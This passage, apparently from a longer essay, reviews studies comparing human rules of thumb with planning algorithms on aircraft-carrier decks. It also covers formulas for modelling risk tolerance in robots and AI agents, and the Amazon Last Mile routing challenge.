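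*Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes an interface that let operators set goals and left the details to the program. Operators dragged four groups (airborne aircraft, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles) into order of importance, and the order set the weights. They could also mark individual aircraft as priorities and move a task earlier or later on an aircraft's timeline. The program treated these requests as soft constraints, which it could miss by a set margin, and it widened the margin if no plan would otherwise fit. The operator then compared the old and new schedules and decided whether to accept the new one.

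### Three emergencies

The researchers simulated three scenarios. In each, an operator replanned either by hand, using only the nine rules, or with the program. A baseline kept the original schedule. Because task durations varied at random, the team ran each combination of scenario and method 30 times, for a total of 270 runs.

| Scenario | What went wrong | Plan from the rules | Plan from the program |
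|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: 20 aircraft launching | Catapult 3 failed, with catapult 1 already blocked | Split the aircraft evenly between catapults 2 and 4 | Same |
| Moderate: 20 aircraft landing | One aircraft leaked fuel and another leaked hydraulic fluid | Fuel leak up 11 places, hydraulic leak back 7 | Fuel leak up 1 place, hydraulic leak back 6 |
| Complex: 18 aircraft landing, short of fuel | Two drones had to launch urgently, then an aircraft leaked fuel | Fuel leak to the front, both drones to catapult 2 | Fuel leak up 1 place, almost every other aircraft reordered, both drones to catapult 2 |

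The rules did better on 11 of 17 comparisons and the program on three, with no significant difference on the other three. The program's three wins all came in the moderate scenario, where the mission took 54.4 minutes with the program and 55.5 with the rules. In the complex scenario it took 47.2 minutes with the program and 45.9 with the rules. Mission times in the simple scenario did not differ significantly.

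The eleven-to-three score is less decisive than it sounds. Several measures overlap, since aircraft that wait longer to land are also active for longer and tend to lengthen the mission. Another measure was how soon the aircraft with the fuel leak landed, and the rules called for landing that aircraft earlier. Someone who cared only about the fleet's total time would not count this as a win. The experiment with six drone planners had the opposite bias, because its two measures favoured the planner's fixed objective.

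The program's plans also contained some human judgement. Its formula doesn't reward landing later, and the hydraulic leak had raised that aircraft's priority to 5, so the aircraft probably moved back six places because of the operator's request. The plans made by hand tested the veterans' rules but not their full judgement, which might include knowing when to break those rules.

### Optimal on paper

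A poor search does not explain the program's results. The program stopped searching after about half a second, but its plans were within roughly 2% of the best that a standard optimiser could find, and in the moderate scenario they were always optimal. However, the model it optimised left out some of what happened in the simulation.

The program used an average time for crew members to reach an aircraft, because tracking each person's position would have made the problem too large to solve in real time. Averages can mislead when one thing has to wait for another. Suppose an aircraft and its launch crew each take either four or six minutes to reach a catapult, with equal chances. Each takes five minutes on average, but the launch needs both, so the average wait is 5.5 minutes. The delay can then hold up later aircraft in the queue. In the simple scenario, the program's plans kept the crew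 and aircraft active for longer than the rules' plans did, and Ryan and colleagues think the missing crew positions were the likely reason. The extra work was only about a minute per crew member.

The program also did not account for delays caused by changing the landing order. In the simulation, each change delayed the aircraft slightly, which could delay others too. If each change took ten seconds, a plan that saved 120 seconds by moving 17 aircraft would add 170 seconds of delay. Something similar happened in the complex scenario, where the delays cancelled the benefit of the new order. The operator who followed the rules avoided most of these delays by moving one aircraft and leaving the others in sequence.

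The researchers had not deliberately built this cost into the simulation, and no handler could have learned the rule from it. But a rule against unnecessary changes works even when nobody can list everything a change might disrupt, while the planner needs each of those costs in its model. In this way, a rule of thumb can preserve an unstated factor long after its users have forgotten the reason for it, if they ever knew it.

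An earlier version of the test exposed a simpler fault. When a crew member crossed the safety line around a catapult, the simulation switched the catapult off until the person had moved away. The program planned as if the catapult were permanently out of action, while the rules were based on the assumption that the person would soon move. In that version, manual planning beat the program in the simple scenario on both mission time and a measure of how well vehicles avoided collisions. The difference in mission time was no longer significant in the later article.

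After the first two scenarios, Ryan and colleagues suggested in their 2011 paper that algorithms might outperform human planners as the deck became more complex. The third scenario did not support this. In a thesis on the same tests, *Assessing the performance of human-automation collaborative planning systems*, Ryan (2011) reports that the program did poorly in both the simple and the complex scenarios, while human planning gave relatively consistent results throughout.

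A real deck would add another source of error, because the planner treats the position of everything on it as known. Cummings told MIT News that the crew, equipment and aircraft would need sensors such as radio tags. *Computer Vision for Carriers* (Goodman, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that carriers cannot install location hardware such as GPS sensors, and describes sailors identifying aircraft by hand and entering their positions in a digital Ouija Board. The paper's prototype tracks aircraft with cameras instead. This would give a planner better position data but would not change the criteria for a good schedule.

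### What the safety margin cost

Some of the rules accepted delays to guard against unlikely accidents. Landing the aircraft with the fuel leak almost immediately reduced the chance that a blocked strip or a missed landing would leave it without fuel. The aircraft with the hydraulic leak landed near the end because a crash could close the strip for half an hour or more, and aircraft still in the air might then run out of fuel. In the complex scenario, sending both drones to catapult 2 kept the landing strip clear, even if the launches took longer.

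The program treated fuel mainly as a limit, like the 100 km ceiling in the earlier example. Once a plan met that limit, the only reason to land the leaking aircraft sooner was its higher priority. This approach saved 1.1 minutes in the moderate scenario, or about 2% of the mission. It also cut the total time aircraft waited to land from 223 minutes to 209, a reduction of about 42 seconds per aircraft.

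Ryan and colleagues found no major loss of safety from the program's thinner margins, and they suggest that schedules may be more flexible than the veterans assume. Thirty runs are too few to show this, though it may be true. If a plan had a 1% chance of losing an aircraft, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no losses in 30 runs, and even at 5% there would be a 21% chance. The failures also occurred at set times, whereas a margin is most useful when a second failure follows the first. The researchers note that neither method could make vehicles move faster or change the interval between landings, and that this may explain why the lack of caution did so little harm.

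The times are also uncertain because no published data on deck operations existed, so the team estimated task durations from interviews, videos, training exercises and a visit to a carrier. Naval staff judged the simulation realistic, but nobody formally validated it. If the estimates were slightly wrong, a difference of about a minute could reverse. The difference in caution is easier to trust because it is visible in the plans.

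### A pilot with shaky landings

Ryan used the example of a pilot with a history of shaky landings to explain to MIT News why a person should still approve the schedule. A handler who knew about this history might bring the pilot in early so that there would be time for another try "if he botches it". Ryan said this was hard to program but easy for a person to understand.

The benefit of an early landing slot depends on how often the pilot misses. Suppose an aircraft has fuel for 20 more minutes and a second attempt takes ten. If it first tries to land after five minutes, it can try again, but if it first tries after 15 minutes, it cannot. For a pilot who misses 30% of the time, the earlier slot cuts the chance of running out of fuel from 30% to 9%, assuming the attempts are independent. For a pilot who misses 5% of the time, it cuts the chance from 5% to 0.25%. The reduction is more than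 four times as large for the first pilot in percentage points, but a planner that gave every pilot the same miss rate would have no basis for choosing between them.

The integer program could not represent the second attempt, because its constraints required each aircraft to land exactly once, and no choice of weights would have corrected that. A handler could still mark the aircraft as a priority or drag its landing forward, but neither input would include the reason for the request. If the requests were incompatible, the program would widen the margin on all of them. It would have no information that a few minutes' delay mattered little to one aircraft but would deprive the other of its second chance.

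A handler's reasoning is also harder to reduce to a rule than it looks. The veterans move back an aircraft with a hydraulic leak, although its landing is risky too. They do this because a damaged aircraft may block the strip for everyone, whereas a pilot who misses the wires mostly uses up his own fuel. A planner with a single penalty for risky landings would get one of these cases wrong.

### Learning from recorded play

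In the same project, Michini and How's *A Human-Interactive Course of Action Planner for Aircraft Carrier Deck Operations* instead modelled the deck as a Markov decision process in which an aircraft could miss the wires and return to the Marshal stack, and catapults and the landing strip could fail. Michini and How then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a coded objective from recordings of a person running the deck.

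With five aircraft, the model already has about 500 billion possible states, too many to set a separate score for each, so Michini and How calculated the scores as a weighted sum of 24 factors. These included the number of aircraft at each location and fuel level, the number that had run out of fuel in the air, and the number of priority aircraft still flying. The researchers chose the factors by hand, and the algorithm fitted the weights to the factor totals in the recordings.

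The "expert" was one of the researchers playing a computer game based on the model. In ten games he played safely, filling the tanks before launch and landing the aircraft with the least fuel first, while also attending to priority aircraft. In another ten he took risks to save time, launching aircraft before they had refuelled and mostly ignoring priorities. The games are weak evidence of what real handlers prefer, but they gave the researchers a known answer to check the method against.

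The learned policies reproduced the broad difference between the two styles. In games with four aircraft, the safe policy landed the priority aircraft first almost every time it had the choice, and the risky policy did so about half the time. The table compares two of the factor totals, which measure how much aircraft used the refuelling stations and the Marshal stack, giving less weight to later use.

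| | Refuelling: recorded | Refuelling: learned | Marshal stack: recorded | Marshal stack: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four aircraft, safe | 0.316 | 0.301 | 0.092 | 0.136 |
| Four aircraft, risky | 0.192 | 0.161 | 0.127 | 0.110 |
| Eight aircraft, safe | 0.330 | 0.281 | 0.129 | 0.087 |
| Eight aircraft, risky | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.122 | 0.084 |

Michini and How describe the match with four aircraft as close. That is fair for refuelling, but the learned safe policy's figure for the Marshal stack was 48% too high. It was also higher than the learned risky policy's figure, whereas in the recordings the risky policy's was higher. With eight aircraft, both learned policies' figures for the stack were about a third too low. Michini and How suspect this was because they could only approximate the best policy for so many aircraft. That approximation also weakens the method's guarantee of near-expert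 performance.

Even a perfect match would have left the usual ambiguity about the player's own weights. Michini and How also acknowledge that there is no systematic way to know whether their list of factors is complete. The list includes nothing about pilots, so if a handler brought a shaky pilot in early, the algorithm would receive data showing only an aircraft landing out of turn, and might attribute that to fuel, priority or chance.

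### Emergencies that nobody demonstrated

Michini and How also made the landing strip fail three times as often. The risky policies, both the human player's and the learned one, then lost far more aircraft than before, because aircraft that had launched without refuelling ran out of fuel while waiting for repairs to the strip. Skipping refuelling looks efficient when failures are rare, but a program that copies it takes on the same risk.

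Recordings of routine operations may leave the most important weights undetermined. If no aircraft crashes in any of the ten games, the crash count is always zero, and a penalty of 100 points for a crash may fit the recordings as well as a penalty of 10,000, as long as the other weights are enough to make the planner keep the tanks full. The two penalties might never lead to different choices on an ordinary day, but they could if a handler had to choose between a small risk to one aircraft and a long delay for all the others.

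This is awkward for the planner's intended use. Michini and How wanted its schedules to resemble the operator's in normal conditions, so that the operator would trust its suggestions in an emergency. But agreement in normal conditions is weak evidence of how well the planner will perform in an emergency, and it could lead operators to rely on the planner in the situations it had learned least about from the demonstrations.

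Experts could play through simulated emergencies, which would at least cover the ones the designers had thought of. Interviews can provide some of the same information with less effort, because a veteran can say what to do in a situation that has never occurred. The rule to stop work when anyone is in immediate danger came from such interviews. Michini and How's planner could not have learned it from any number of recordings, because its model has no people on the deck.

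## Routes through risky places and models of risk tolerance

How heavily a planner should penalise a rare disaster depends partly on how much risk its users will accept, and people differ widely in this. Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, asked 82 people to choose between quick, risky routes and slow, safe ones. Of three formulas that a robot could use to score risk, cumulative prospect theory, which comes from psychology, matched these choices most closely. However, the method of comparison guaranteed that it would match them at least as well as the other two. A formula that predicts people's choices well may also be a poor objective for a planner that chooses on their behalf.

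### Shopping in a pandemic

The participants, aged 21 to 32, had links to one university, and most had a background in engineering. In an online survey, they imagined working for the grocery-delivery service Instacart during the COVID-19 pandemic. They had to get from a shop's entrance to the milk, and faster shopping would earn better ratings and tips. A map showed three paths. Path A took 20 minutes and passed at most one sick person, path C took ten minutes and passed one or two, and path B took five minutes and passed two or three.

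For each sick person, participants saw how severe the illness was and the chance of being coughed at. The researchers left the consequences of a cough vague so that participants would judge the danger for themselves. After three practice rounds, each participant named a favourite and a least favourite path in each of nine trials. Path A was always the safest and path B the riskiest, but the difference in risk between them varied from trial to trial.

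Suresh and colleagues scored path A, the safest, as 0, path C as 0.5 and path B, the quickest, as 1. The favourites averaged 0.60 and the least favourites 0.40, so participants leaned slightly towards speed. Individual averages for the favourites ran from 0 to 1, so at least one person always took the safest path and at least one always took the quickest. *Design of Intuitive and Risk-Perception-Aware Robotic Navigation Algorithms* (Suresh, 2022), a thesis that covers the same study, treats the lean towards speed as evidence against the popular assumption that people are generally risk-averse. This evidence is weak because participants only imagined the cough and faced no risk of infection from it. Someone who dislikes risk might also accept exposure to a cough to save 15 minutes.

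Participants' self-reports barely predicted which paths they preferred. Scores on an eight-item questionnaire about everyday risk-taking had a correlation of 0.009 with their favourite paths, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For a questionnaire on how much they tended to hurry, the correlation was 0.038. The study was large enough to make a correlation above about 0.25 unlikely in either case. These questionnaires would therefore have given a designer almost no help in setting a robot's risk tolerance.

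### Three formulas for one gamble

A hypothetical choice between two routes shows how the main formulas for risk tolerance work. The short route usually takes 10 minutes, but it has a 5% chance of a blockage that increases the time to 110 minutes. The long route always takes 18 minutes. The short route averages 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 110 = 15 minutes, so a planner that minimises expected time takes it.

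The first formula is expected utility with a curved function. For costs, engineers often use an exponential curve, on which each extra minute hurts more than the one before. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, use this version:

adjusted cost = (1/θ) × ln(average of e^(θ × cost))

The parameter θ sets the planner's risk tolerance. When θ is near zero, the risk-adjusted cost of a plan is close to its ordinary average cost. A positive θ makes the planner avoid risk, and a negative θ makes it seek risk. With θ at 0.005, the short route counts as 16.4 minutes and the planner still takes it. With θ at 0.02, it counts as 23.9 minutes and the planner takes the long route. Chandra and colleagues estimate θ for a human driver from behaviour such as speeding and overtaking, so that a self-driving car can predict how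 the driver will merge. If θ is too extreme, the adjusted cost can become infinite, and the planner can no longer compare plans.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at bad outcomes:

CVaR = average cost over the worst fraction q of cases

The worst 10% of trips on the short route are the 5% with a blockage and another 5% without one, so their average is (110 + 10) ÷ 2 = 60 minutes. The long route's average is 18 minutes, so the planner chooses the long route. It would make the same choice for any q below 62.5%, while a q of 100% gives the ordinary average. The setting is easy to explain to a user, but it ignores trips outside the worst q%. At a q of 5%, the planner would reject the short route even if its normal time fell from ten minutes to one.

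Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory in 1992 as a description of how people choose, not as advice. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, then bends both the outcomes and the probabilities:

value of a gain of x = x^α

value of a loss of x = −λ × x^β

weight of a probability p = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When λ is above 1, a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. When γ is below 1, the theory overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Gains and losses can have different values of γ. If there are several gains or several losses, the theory applies the last formula to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of losing at least an hour.

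Suppose the traveller treats the long route's 18 minutes as normal. The short route then offers a 95% chance of gaining 8 minutes and a 5% chance of losing 92, for an expected gain of 7.6 − 4.6 = 3 minutes. With commonly used settings (α and β at 0.88, λ at 2.25, and γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses), the 5% chance counts as about 11% and the 95% chance as about 79%. The gain then contributes 4.9 and the loss −13.4, for a total of −8.5. The long route scores zero, so the traveller takes it.

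All three formulas can therefore send someone down the long route, but they differ over a series of choices. A planner using the exponential curve with a positive θ never accepts a gamble that is worse on average than a sure thing. In prospect theory, the same person may buy both a lottery ticket and insurance, because people give too much weight to small chances, whether good or bad.

### Which formula fitted the shoppers

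Suresh and colleagues tested CVaR, prospect theory and plain expected risk, but not a curved utility function. They made three lists of predicted favourites for the nine trials, one from expected risk, one from a risk-averse use of CVaR, and one from prospect theory with settings that made it insensitive to risk. They then measured how far each participant's favourites were from each list on the scale from 0 to 1, and credited each formula with its best match among the kinds of behaviour it can produce.

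| Formula | Lists it could use | Average distance from choices (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | Expected | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| CVaR | Expected, averse | 0.31 to 0.36 |
| Prospect theory | Expected, averse, insensitive | 0.21 to 0.26 |

Prospect theory could not have lost this comparison, because adding a list and keeping the best match can never increase the distance. This flexibility probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. Someone who picked paths at random would average about 0.34 on the best of three unrelated lists, clearly worse than 0.21 to 0.26, so the participants seem to have followed some consistent patterns that the three lists partly captured. Expected risk matched the participants only about as well as it would have matched random choices, which would average between 0.33 and 0.5 on any single list.

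The list that gave prospect theory its advantage described people who were insensitive to risk. A hurried shopper who ignored the coughing would fit that description well without feeling losses more strongly than gains or exaggerating small chances. The result is a good reason to build planners that can represent such people, but it provides little evidence about whether prospect theory describes their psychology correctly.

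The scoring may also have confused risk tolerance with the value of time. Path A always had the least risk, yet the formula for expected risk ranked different paths best in different trials, so it must have weighed minutes against coughs at some rate. A participant who weighed them differently would have seemed to depart from expected risk even if they were neutral towards risk. The opening example had the same problem, since the drone operator's dislike of gambles looked like a higher value placed on the drone.

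### A yellow light and a tower of cups

Robots that work near people often need to predict what those people will do. Many use a "noisily rational" model, in which a person usually picks the best option but sometimes slips:

probability of an option = e^(k × its expected reward) ÷ the sum of the same term for all options

Someone with a large k rarely makes mistakes, and someone with a k of zero chooses at random. At any k, no option is more likely to be chosen than the best one. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compares this model with a "risk-aware" one that uses prospect theory's transformed rewards and probabilities in the same formula.

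In the first test, 30 people recruited online imagined returning a rental car as a traffic light turned yellow. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would incur a late fee. The chance of the light turning red was either 95% or 5%. Some questions gave the exact chance, some gave other drivers' experiences (the light had turned red for 19 of 380 cars), and some gave no information about the chance. Participants had either eight seconds or as long as they liked to answer.

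In every situation, most people stopped. Kwon and colleagues classed stopping as optimal when the light nearly always turned red and suboptimal when it rarely did. The two models reproduced people's choices about equally well when stopping was optimal, but the risk-aware model did much better when it was suboptimal. The noisily rational model cannot predict that a majority will choose the worse option, only that up to half will. When the researchers made one option far better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time, so they were probably paying attention.

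In the risk-aware model, the cautious drivers stopped because they overestimated the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. But running a red light can also kill someone, and the payoffs counted only fines. Kwon and colleagues open with the example of a driver who has the same 95% chance of making the light but risks a ticket or a collision, and they call stopping rational. If participants were also worried about a collision, the model misrepresented that unstated concern as a distorted view of probability. Its predictions for this junction would still be good, but they might fail on an empty test track where nobody could get hurt.

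In the second task, a person and a real robot arm stacked five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower always stood and earned 20 points. The unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. In an online version with 50 people, 84% preferred the stable tower, according to the Stanford AI Lab. Ten people then built towers with the robot and chose the stable one in 75% of trials.

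Calling these choices suboptimal is correct but harsh, because choosing the safe tower lost participants only one point on average. The online participants had also learned the odds from five videos of each tower, and the unstable one stayed standing in one of its five. The stable tower is the better choice if the unstable one stays standing less than 19% of the time, and nobody can distinguish 19% from 20% after five videos. Here, ordinary doubt about the odds would lead to the same choice as a distorted view of them.

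The risk-aware robot's predictions were still useful. The noisily rational robot predicted that people would build the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup they wanted. With the risk-aware robot, the ten participants finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated the work as more efficient, although their preference for that robot fell just short of statistical significance. A robot can keep out of someone's way by predicting which cup they will take, without judging whether the choice is wise.

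A maze game gives better evidence for prospect theory itself. Seventeen people each played two mazes, with two minutes for each. They knew the rewards on every path and that there was a 5% chance they were in a different version of the maze. Twelve chose a 5% chance of 25 points, worth 1.25 on average, over a certain two points. Fifteen chose a path worth about 0.9 points in either version over one that paid 1.6 but carried a 5% chance of losing ten, though the second path was worth slightly more on average.

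At least ten people must have sought risk in one case and avoided it in the other. A curve that always bends the same way cannot produce that pattern, but overweighting small chances can. Kwon and colleagues also fitted both models to each person's choices in one maze and tested them on the other, where the risk-aware model predicted better. This test is fairer than the others because having more adjustable numbers does not guarantee a better fit to new data. Still, the game was small and rushed, and if people were equally likely to gamble or not on the 25 points, at least 12 in a group of 17 would gamble about 7% of the time.

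### Remote drivers and damaged robots

In *PATH*, published in October 2026, Meng, Wang and colleagues moved from predicting people to advising them. They had 15 people drive a ground vehicle by remote control over a hillside near Beijing, for 225 drives in total. The drivers could see only a camera feed and basic data about the vehicle. They could take long routes with gentle slopes or direct ones with slopes of up to 30°. The researchers used a five-question survey to classify four drivers as aggressive, six as neutral and five as conservative.

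The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to train a program that produces five estimates of the penalty for crossing each patch of ground. It combines them according to the driver's group, in a way modelled on CVaR. If the five estimates for a patch are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the aggressive setting averages all of them and gets 0.3. The neutral setting averages the highest three and gets 0.4, and the conservative setting takes the highest, 0.7. The program treats its five speed estimates similarly, recommending the fastest to aggressive drivers and the slowest to conservative ones.

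Meng and colleagues tested the program on people whose drives it had not learned from. The table shows the average distance between the routes it recommended and the routes two of these people drove.

| Setting | Aggressive driver | Conservative driver |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.17 m | 0.58 m |
| Neutral | 0.31 m | 0.29 m |
| Conservative | 0.61 m | 0.15 m |

The right setting roughly halved the neutral setting's distance, and the wrong one roughly doubled it, so a program that isn't sure how to classify someone may do better to stay neutral. But each column describes one person. The study shows that adjusting a single setting can fit two very different drivers, but it doesn't measure how often a questionnaire would choose the right setting. Suresh and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a questionnaire would do this reliably, although their questions were about life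 in general and Meng's were about remote driving.

The survey also mixed questions about how confident drivers were in their control of the vehicle with questions about how they balanced efficiency against safety. A skilled driver may take a steep slope because they are less likely to roll over, without being more willing to accept a rollover. The program's "worst cases" are its most pessimistic estimates of the ground, not accidents with known probabilities, so the conservative setting guards against the program's uncertainty as much as against the terrain.

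Meng's dial reflects a person's risk tolerance, but the acceptable risk can also depend on the mission. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (November 2026), Iqbal and Kumar point out that a damaged robot may need stricter limits near people than on a survey. They simulated four-legged and humanoid robots with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. Each robot could take a direct route over hazards, a mixed route or an easy detour, or decline the mission.

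Some of the planners used a model that had learned only which route to choose, while others used a model that predicted what would happen on each route. One of the predictive models estimated the chance of success on every stretch and multiplied the results. In the paper's illustration, a detour over six gentle slopes, each with a 99.5% chance of success, has a 97% chance overall, compared with 84% for a mixed route. Under a stricter risk limit, a planner with these estimates can switch from the mixed route to the detour. A planner that has learned only to prefer the mixed route can become less confident in it but cannot switch to the second-best route, so it declines.

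Iqbal and Kumar set limits of 10%, 5% and 2% on how often, on average, a planner could choose a route it should have ruled out. The table shows the share of missions each planner declined.

| Robot and limit | Learned choice only | Predicted success on each stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, 10% | 8.7% | 6.9% |
| Four-legged, 5% | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Four-legged, 2% | 60.7% | 11.7% |
| Humanoid, 10% | 32.4% | 22.3% |
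| Humanoid, 5% | 56.6% | 36.4% |
| Humanoid, 2% | 81.8% | 59.9% |

Training the first planner with a fixed penalty for bad routes recovered much of the difference, but no single penalty was best at every limit. On the four-legged robot, the best penalty tested rose from 0.3 to 1 to 10 as the limit tightened. A designer who codes risk tolerance as a single weight therefore has to know in advance how strict every mission will be. A planner that keeps its predictions separate from the limit needs only a new safety margin when the limit changes. Iqbal and Kumar note that a learned choice could also take the limit as an input, but they did not test this.

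The 2% limit is less protective than it sounds, because a route counted as acceptable if its chance of success was at least 70%. A planner could stay within the limit while the robot fell regularly, though someone who asks for "2% risk" probably expects to be choosing how often the robot falls. The 70% threshold is also a risk tolerance, and the designers fixed it.

### Whether to copy people's attitudes to risk

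A planner that acts for someone needs a risk tolerance. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to set it for AI agents that act with little supervision. A "proxy agent" represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An "off-the-shelf tool" is a means to good outcomes, so its developers set its attitude to risk or keep it within narrow bounds. Human professionals vary in the same way, since a personal assistant mostly works as the client wishes, while a lawyer must also follow the profession's rules.

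The case for copying a user's risk tolerance starts from the fact that reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two diners who agree that one restaurant is more than twice as good as another and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. One tries for it and the other books the worse restaurant. Neither is mistaken about the food or the odds, so an assistant that sent both to the better restaurant would follow only the first diner's preference.

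The standard theory of rational choice can explain the cautious diner with a curved utility function, but it cannot explain a famous pattern found by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both choices, the riskier option replaces an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and changes nothing else, so no utility function fits both preferences. Defenders of the theory regard the pattern as an error, while others think it is reasonable to give up some expected money for certainty.

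Copying a distortion is hardest to defend when a choice depends on how someone looks at it. Suppose the long route in the earlier gamble takes 25 minutes instead of 18. With the same prospect-theory settings, a traveller who regards 25 minutes as normal stays on the long route, because the short one might take 85 minutes longer, but a traveller who counts every minute from zero takes the short route. The times and probabilities are identical, and a person might switch between these views depending on how an app displays the routes. A planner that copied the distortion would have to pick one view, and the traveller may have no opinion about which is right.

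Copying a traveller's daily choice can also waste their time when the choice recurs. Over 200 trips, the original short route takes 50 hours on average and the long one takes 60, with only about a 2% chance that the short route turns out slower in total. Someone who refuses the gamble each morning might accept it for the whole series if they saw these totals. If so, a planner that copied the daily refusal would waste ten hours of their time on average. The totals don't settle what the planner should do on a day when the traveller has a plane to catch.

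One proposal for serving people's considered aims is to fit prospect theory to their choices and then remove the parts that look like mistakes. In the original gamble, this would keep the curve for gains and losses but drop the extra weight on losses and use the true probabilities. The short route's score would rise from −8.5 to about +3, and the planner would overrule the traveller. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, calls this "CPT debiasing" and argues that it fails even if prospect theory describes people accurately and expected utility is the right standard. Thoma doubts that the remaining curve measures what the method's supporters intend, and objects that it imposes risk neutrality.

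For example, in the gamble, a traveller with the exponential curve and a θ of 0.02 would also have taken the long route, and would have been fully consistent. If an analyst fitted prospect theory to that choice and "corrected" it, the planner would replace a legitimate dislike of long delays with the analyst's own attitude.

People may not have a considered preference to recover. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, discusses the economist Robert Sugden's objection to theories that assume a rational agent inside each person, with hidden preferences that psychological biases obscure. If people work out what they want partly by choosing, a designer who claims to serve their hidden preferences is partly inventing them.

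A planner can avoid some of this dispute by correcting the traveller's beliefs about risk without trying to change their attitude to it. It could tell the traveller that blockages occur on one trip in 20, show the totals for a year, and then ask which route they prefer. If the traveller still chooses the long route, the planner has little basis for overruling them. Better information may leave many cautious choices unchanged, since most of Kwon's drivers stopped even when they knew the light turned red only 5% of the time. The answers also have to come from decisions with real consequences because, as Clatterbuck and colleagues warn, people's hypothetical choices about risk are a poor guide to their real ones.

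Respect for the user's attitude to risk is a weaker argument when other people bear the risk. A shopper who walks past three sick people may infect another customer, and a remote driver who tolerates rollovers may endanger anyone standing below the slope. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers have duties to society as well as to users, which may require limits on how reckless an agent can be. A planner could let its operator choose any risk setting on an empty hillside and enforce a stricter one near a footpath, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable for passersby who don't use the planner.

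## Delivery drivers and motorists who leave the computed route

Most participants in these risk experiments imagined the danger or played for points. Drivers on real roads live with the results of their choices, and phones and delivery systems record millions of those choices. The records show that people often leave the quickest computed route. Their reasons are much less clear, because the records rarely include the route the computer proposed, the time it would actually have taken, or the driver's explanation.

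### Predicting the order of stops

Planning a delivery van's day is a version of the travelling salesman problem, finding the quickest tour that visits every stop once. Software can now find a nearly perfect answer for 150 stops in about a second, but drivers often change the order. In 2021, Amazon and MIT ran a competition to learn from these changes. Entrants had to predict the order in which experienced drivers had visited the stops, rather than find the quickest tour. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 teams entered, and the organisers hoped that anticipating drivers' changes would lead to safer, more efficient routes and more satisfied drivers.

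*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data used in the challenge. Entrants trained their programs on 6,112 routes that Amazon drivers had driven in 2018 in Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston, and the organisers tested the programs on another 3,072. The average training route had 148 stops and took 8.1 hours. Amazon rated each route's quality as high, medium or low, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. All the test routes were rated high.

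For each test route, the organisers compared the predicted tour with the real one using two measures. One used only the stops' positions in the sequence, and the other also accounted for the travel times between them. The score was the product of the two measures, scaled so that a perfect match scored zero.

Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, describe the winning entry, which scored 0.0248 and earned them $100,000. The runners-up scored 0.0353. The winning program looked for quick tours but penalised those that broke rules the team had found in the drivers' routes. It repeatedly cut three or four links in a tour and rejoined the pieces in a different order, keeping the change only if the tour became quicker without incurring a larger penalty. The main rules were:

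- Finish one zone before starting the next. Amazon divides its delivery areas into small zones, and a typical route had about 20 of them, with seven or so stops in each.
- Visit the zones in a familiar order. The program found a past route from the same depot with many of the same zones and copied its order where possible.
- Follow the zone labels. Drivers tended to go through zones 1D, 2D and 3D, then return through 3C, 2C and 1C, like someone mowing a lawn in rows.

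The second- and third-placed teams, whose reports appear in *Technical Proceedings of the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Winkenbach, Parks and Noszek, 2021), also planned zone by zone. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) reports that, on the challenge data, learned rules about zones predict unseen routes better than learned travel costs alone.

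The table shows how several kinds of tour scored on 1,107 high-quality training routes, using a later version of the winning program.

| Tour | Score | Average driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 | not given |
| Quickest | 0.070 | 181 minutes |
| Quickest that finishes each zone | 0.049 | 187 minutes |
| Winning program, later version | 0.020 | not given |
| Quickest that keeps the driver's order of zones | 0.005 | not given |
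| Driver's own | 0 | 204 minutes |

The drivers' tours took 23 minutes (12.9%) longer than the quickest ones, and finishing each zone first accounts for only about six of those minutes. However, the comparison covers only driving. In Amazon's figures, an average route includes 4.5 hours for serving customers and 3.6 hours for driving. If the warehouse packs each zone's parcels together, a driver who finishes one zone at a time should spend less time searching the van. Saving ten seconds at each of 148 stops would more than make up for the 23 extra minutes of driving.

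### Amazon's plan or the drivers' choice

Drivers may have worked zone by zone because Amazon planned their routes that way. *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) says that the planned routes usually have drivers finish one zone before going to the next, although drivers may change the order of the zones. Amazon did not release the planned routes, so a driver who followed the plan exactly would seem to have a strong preference for working zone by zone. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how far their program recovered drivers' behaviour rather than Amazon's planning process.

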